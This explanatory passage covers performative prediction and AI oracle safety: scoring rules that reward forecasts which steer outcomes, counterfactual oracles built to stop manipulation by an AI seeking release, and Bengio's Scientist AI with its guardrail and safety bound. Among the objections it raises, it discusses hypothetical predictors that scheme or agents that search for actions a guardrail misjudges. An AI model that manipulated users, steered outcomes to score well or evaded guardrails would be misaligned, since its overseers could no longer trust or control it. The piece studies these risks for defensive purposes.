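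The score doesn't depend on whether the bank survives. If the constant in the formula were 0.11 instead of 0.1, the high forecasts would score better than the low ones, so the forecaster would score best by helping to ruin the bank.

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means it rewards honest forecasts as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that when forecasts can affect the outcome, proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. Chan also constructed a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in a model of yes-or-no forecasts.

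Log loss shares this problem with every other strictly proper scoring rule. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that for each such rule there are cases like the bank, with a single fixed point and a better-scoring forecast elsewhere. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. With two possible outcomes, a specially designed rule can make the error as small as desired, but only by making accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others. For example, a human expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

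Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes and a standard quadratic score. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it brought about averaged 0.10. These were toy cases with simple linear effects, so they are weak evidence of how strongly real forecasts move real banks. But the problem remains a standard objection to oracles, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists it among the fundamental issues with them.

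### When training rewards steering

Performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence their own outcomes, distinguishes two ways of improving a forecast. A forecaster can choose the forecast and its consequences together, as in the table, or treat the outcomes as given and only try to match them. Pre-training works the second way because its documents are already written, so it gives the model no reason to steer the outcomes.

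The same holds if a developer repeatedly collects new outcomes and trains on them as fixed data. Suppose a model publishes a forecast of 0.9 for many banks like the one above. About 82% of them fail, so training on the records moves the forecast to 0.82. In the next round 75.6% fail, and further rounds bring the forecast towards 0.5. Training never rewards the model for making failures more predictable.

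Training a predictor to have no stake in its answers doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and the forecast has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. With repeated retraining, a forecast that starts at 0.55 drifts down to 0.1, while one that starts at 0.65 climbs to 0.9. The training doesn't favor a bank run, but the starting forecast can still lead to one.

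Later training can introduce the incentive. Suppose a developer runs two versions of a model for a year, one that publishes 0.5 for such banks and one that publishes 0.96, and keeps the version with the lower loss. The developer has selected the version whose forecasts influence events, perhaps without noticing. Reinforcement learning on the accuracy of live, published forecasts could make the same selection automatically, but training on questions whose outcomes are already known would not, because no answer can change those outcomes. Training on human ratings, described earlier, is a more common way to reward a model for its effect on readers.

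### An oracle scored only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, looked for a design that would be safe even if the oracle were an arbitrarily intelligent agent that wanted to manipulate its users into releasing it. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. Users ask a question whose answer an automatic system will be able to check later.
2. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs, and nobody ever sees the oracle's answer.
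3. After an erasure, the automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read its answer.

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best policy is to give the answer that would be most accurate if nobody saw it. Suppose the bank has a 20% chance of failing when no forecast is published. The oracle answers 20%. When people read this, the chance rises to 26%, so the published answer is slightly too low, but the oracle did not choose it to make the bank more or less likely to fail.

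Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies under this scheme. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true once people read it, but the training did not reward the network for giving that forecast. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased and stayed well above zero when people read them.

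For some questions, people need to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants people to act on the warnings and so prevent them from coming true. A counterfactual oracle describes the disaster that would happen without the warning. The same paper proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the model world that the system uses for planning, so users need not lose any real answers.

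The original design restricts what people can ask:

- The automatic system must be able to find out the right answer during an erasure. "Will this treatment work?" is useful only if someone then really tests the treatment, without having seen the oracle's answer.
- After an erasure, users must not put the same question to another oracle. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.
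- The oracle cannot forecast the results of publishing its own answer, since its reward never depends on them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. Users read the answer before the outcome is known, so it can still be self-fulfilling. For example, predicting which share will rise most this week may lead investors to buy it. The design works best for questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

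### How the Scientist AI separates claims from facts

These designs restrain an oracle that might have the goal of manipulating people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor that never develops that goal. The design, called the Scientist AI, is the main project of LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025.

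The predictor receives a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training data come from the same kinds of sources as a language model's, but software first rewrites them into two kinds of record, a step called contextualization.

A communication act records that somebody said something, with the source and date where known. For example, a page from the Flat Earth Society becomes a true record that the society made a certain claim in 2025, even though the claim is false. Greetings and statements of taste also become true records of what people said. The software reserves a separate factual form for direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements, and treats everything else as a communication act.

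During training, the predictor has to explain why the records look as they do. When it explains why someone wrote that the Earth is flat, one hypothesis it must include is that the Earth really is flat. It writes this hypothesis in the factual form and gives it a probability. Other hypotheses, such as that members of a group repeat one another's beliefs, may explain the records better.

The ideal predictor would give each statement its Bayesian posterior probability. To get this probability, it would start with a broad prior over causal explanations of the world, favouring short ones, and update that prior on the records. No computer can calculate this exactly, so the real predictor is a neural network trained to approximate it. A second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that may help with a hard question, much as a chain of thought does. The predictor assigns probabilities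 to these statements and averages over several sets of them.

### "Is x true?" and "What comes next?"

The Scientist AI would treat the earlier health myth, which 60% of documents repeat, differently than a base model would. Suppose its data also include a medical trial, recorded as a measurement, that found no effect. This result would have a 10% chance if the myth is true and a 95% chance if it is false. Suppose also that the myth's popularity is twice as likely if it is true, and that the prior odds are even. The odds that the myth is true are then 2 × 0.10/0.95 = 0.21, or a probability of 17%.

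The predictor can assign 17% to "the myth is true" and 60% to "the next document on this subject repeats the myth" without contradiction. A base model gives only the second probability. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that prompting for a different persona still yields only what a person would say.

The factual form also avoids the weakness of writing "this is a verified answer" in a prompt. In the Scientist AI's data, an author who writes those words has only made another claim. Authors can't give their own claims the factual label unless the software that rewrites the data makes a mistake.

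That software doesn't exist in finished form. Bengio and colleagues state what it must do but give no algorithm. They also assume that the predictor will learn to use the factual form correctly on subjects such as history and psychology, where the data consist almost entirely of people's claims. They argue that the same words appear in claims, measurements and hypotheses, so giving each word one consistent meaning is the simplest way to explain the data. This is plausible, but it needs to be tested in real networks. They suggest checking whether answers stay the same when questions are paraphrased or translated, and whether the predictor distinguishes "x" from "someone said x".

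### Keeping consequences out of the training

Bengio and colleagues require consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of what its published answers cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and the developer's choice between two versions in the bank example. Later observations of what an answer led to can enter the data for a future training run as ordinary records, but they cannot serve as rewards.

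The predictor can still predict consequences, including those of its own answers. During training it learns to answer questions such as "If the published forecast were 0.3, how likely would the bank be to fail?" The right answer is 0.34, and the predictor's output can't change that. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge in *The Scientist AI* that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

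A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a number q for which

q = the predicted chance of failure if q is published

For the bank, this gives 0.5. If there are several solutions, the scaffold chooses by explicit rules that people can inspect. With the newspaper's three fixed points, it could publish 0.1 because that forecast makes a bank run least likely. If there is no solution, it publishes the number that comes closest to being one.

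The scaffold also contains a guardrail. Before it releases an answer, it asks the predictor how likely a specified harm would be if it released the answer and if it withheld it. It withholds the answer if

log odds of harm if released − log odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

where α is a limit set by the designers. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the difference is 0.70, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 would block it.

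The complete system therefore selects answers partly for their effects, even though the predictor is supposed to have no stake in its answers. The scaffold follows rules that its designers wrote down.

### The safety bound

A network might become dangerous during training even if the objective is sound. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. Their theorem states that at any point in training

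chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. Training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors among those with similar loss by at most C. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which would rule nothing out.

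The proof is only a few lines long, so the argument depends mainly on the reasons for thinking that R and C are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot causes serious harm only if it wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. C should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors.

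The theorem does not require the independence assumed in the example for illustration. Real errors often have a common cause. A predictor that misunderstood what makes a person vulnerable could misjudge all 10,000 replies at once. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misreading could be dangerous, but expect it to be rare and to conflict with other things the predictor has learned. In practice, neither R nor C can be calculated directly. R would be especially hard to measure at the low losses that matter, because a random network almost never predicts well. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

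The wider safety case also needs the guardrail to work when the ideal posterior runs it, and needs data that nobody has selected in order to steer the predictor. Even if all this holds, Bengio and colleagues exclude a good deal:

- Honest mistakes that come from too little data or computation.
- Dangers that the posterior itself fails to recognise, since the theorem measures harm by the posterior's probabilities and not by what really happens.
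- Deliberate misuse, hostile inputs, and interactions between several predictors.
- Agents that use the predictor as a component.

They also claim to solve only part of the problem of latent knowledge. The Explainer puts some of the reasoning into words, but the network could still hold information that never appears in them. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

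### Objections

Bengio and colleagues say that the software labelling the data can record a disputed claim as a claim and leave the predictor to judge whether it is true, so no one has to decide that beforehand. This also works for moral disputes, because people who disagree about whether an act is wrong can agree on who said so. For measurements, someone still has to decide which instruments and studies to trust. In the example of the stolen diamond, it would be safe to record as fact that "the camera showed a diamond", but recording that "the diamond was in the vault" would build the deception into the data.

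Another worry is that a predictor good enough to model scheming agents might start scheming itself. A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper on the Scientist AI, argued that a powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that flaws in its model of the world could produce the equivalent of lasting goals. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* likewise argues that the system would probably have the same alignment failures as agents. Bengio and colleagues answer that representing a schemer is different from being one, and that a predictor that assigns some probability to a hidden schemer should raise its estimate of harm, which makes the guardrail stricter. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder. This is a good answer to the claim that prediction must produce goals, but it can't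 exclude a goal that arises by accident in the network, so the case depends on C and R.

Even a predictor without goals is easy to turn into an agent. A program can ask it which of many actions is most likely to achieve a goal, then carry out the best one. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of earlier work by Bengio and others, observes that no theorem about training can rule out someone adding such a program. Bengio does not try to prevent it. He told 80,000 Hours that the world demands agents and that he is working on one with similar safety guarantees. Its goals would be written into the surrounding program, where people could inspect them. He also warned that, in the combined system, a clever agent could search for actions that the guardrail wrongly judges to be safe, much as users search for prompts that defeat a chatbot's restrictions. He proposes that the predictor estimate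 how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can reject actions it cannot reliably judge, but this helps only if the predictor gives low estimates to the answers it gets wrong.

The most pressing objection may be about competition. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast, says critics worry that the Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Scientist AI can use the same network designs, raw data and computing power as a language model, and could in principle also recover next-word probabilities. But their design doesn't start from an existing language model, so it can't reuse the training that other companies have already paid for.

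LawZero's first goal avoids part of this problem. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero wants to start by building a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. A guardrail only needs to estimate whether a proposed action will cause harm, not write software or plan a cyberattack. For the most capable agents, though, making that estimate may require understanding a plan almost as well as the agent that made it.

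### Results so far

The July 2026 paper reports no experiments. In late November, LawZero's list of publications had only one experimental paper, on whether existing language models can detect disturbances in their own internal activity, and it did not test the Scientist AI. The experiments behind these ideas are therefore still the toy ones, with 26 invented companies and simulated forecasts.

LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.
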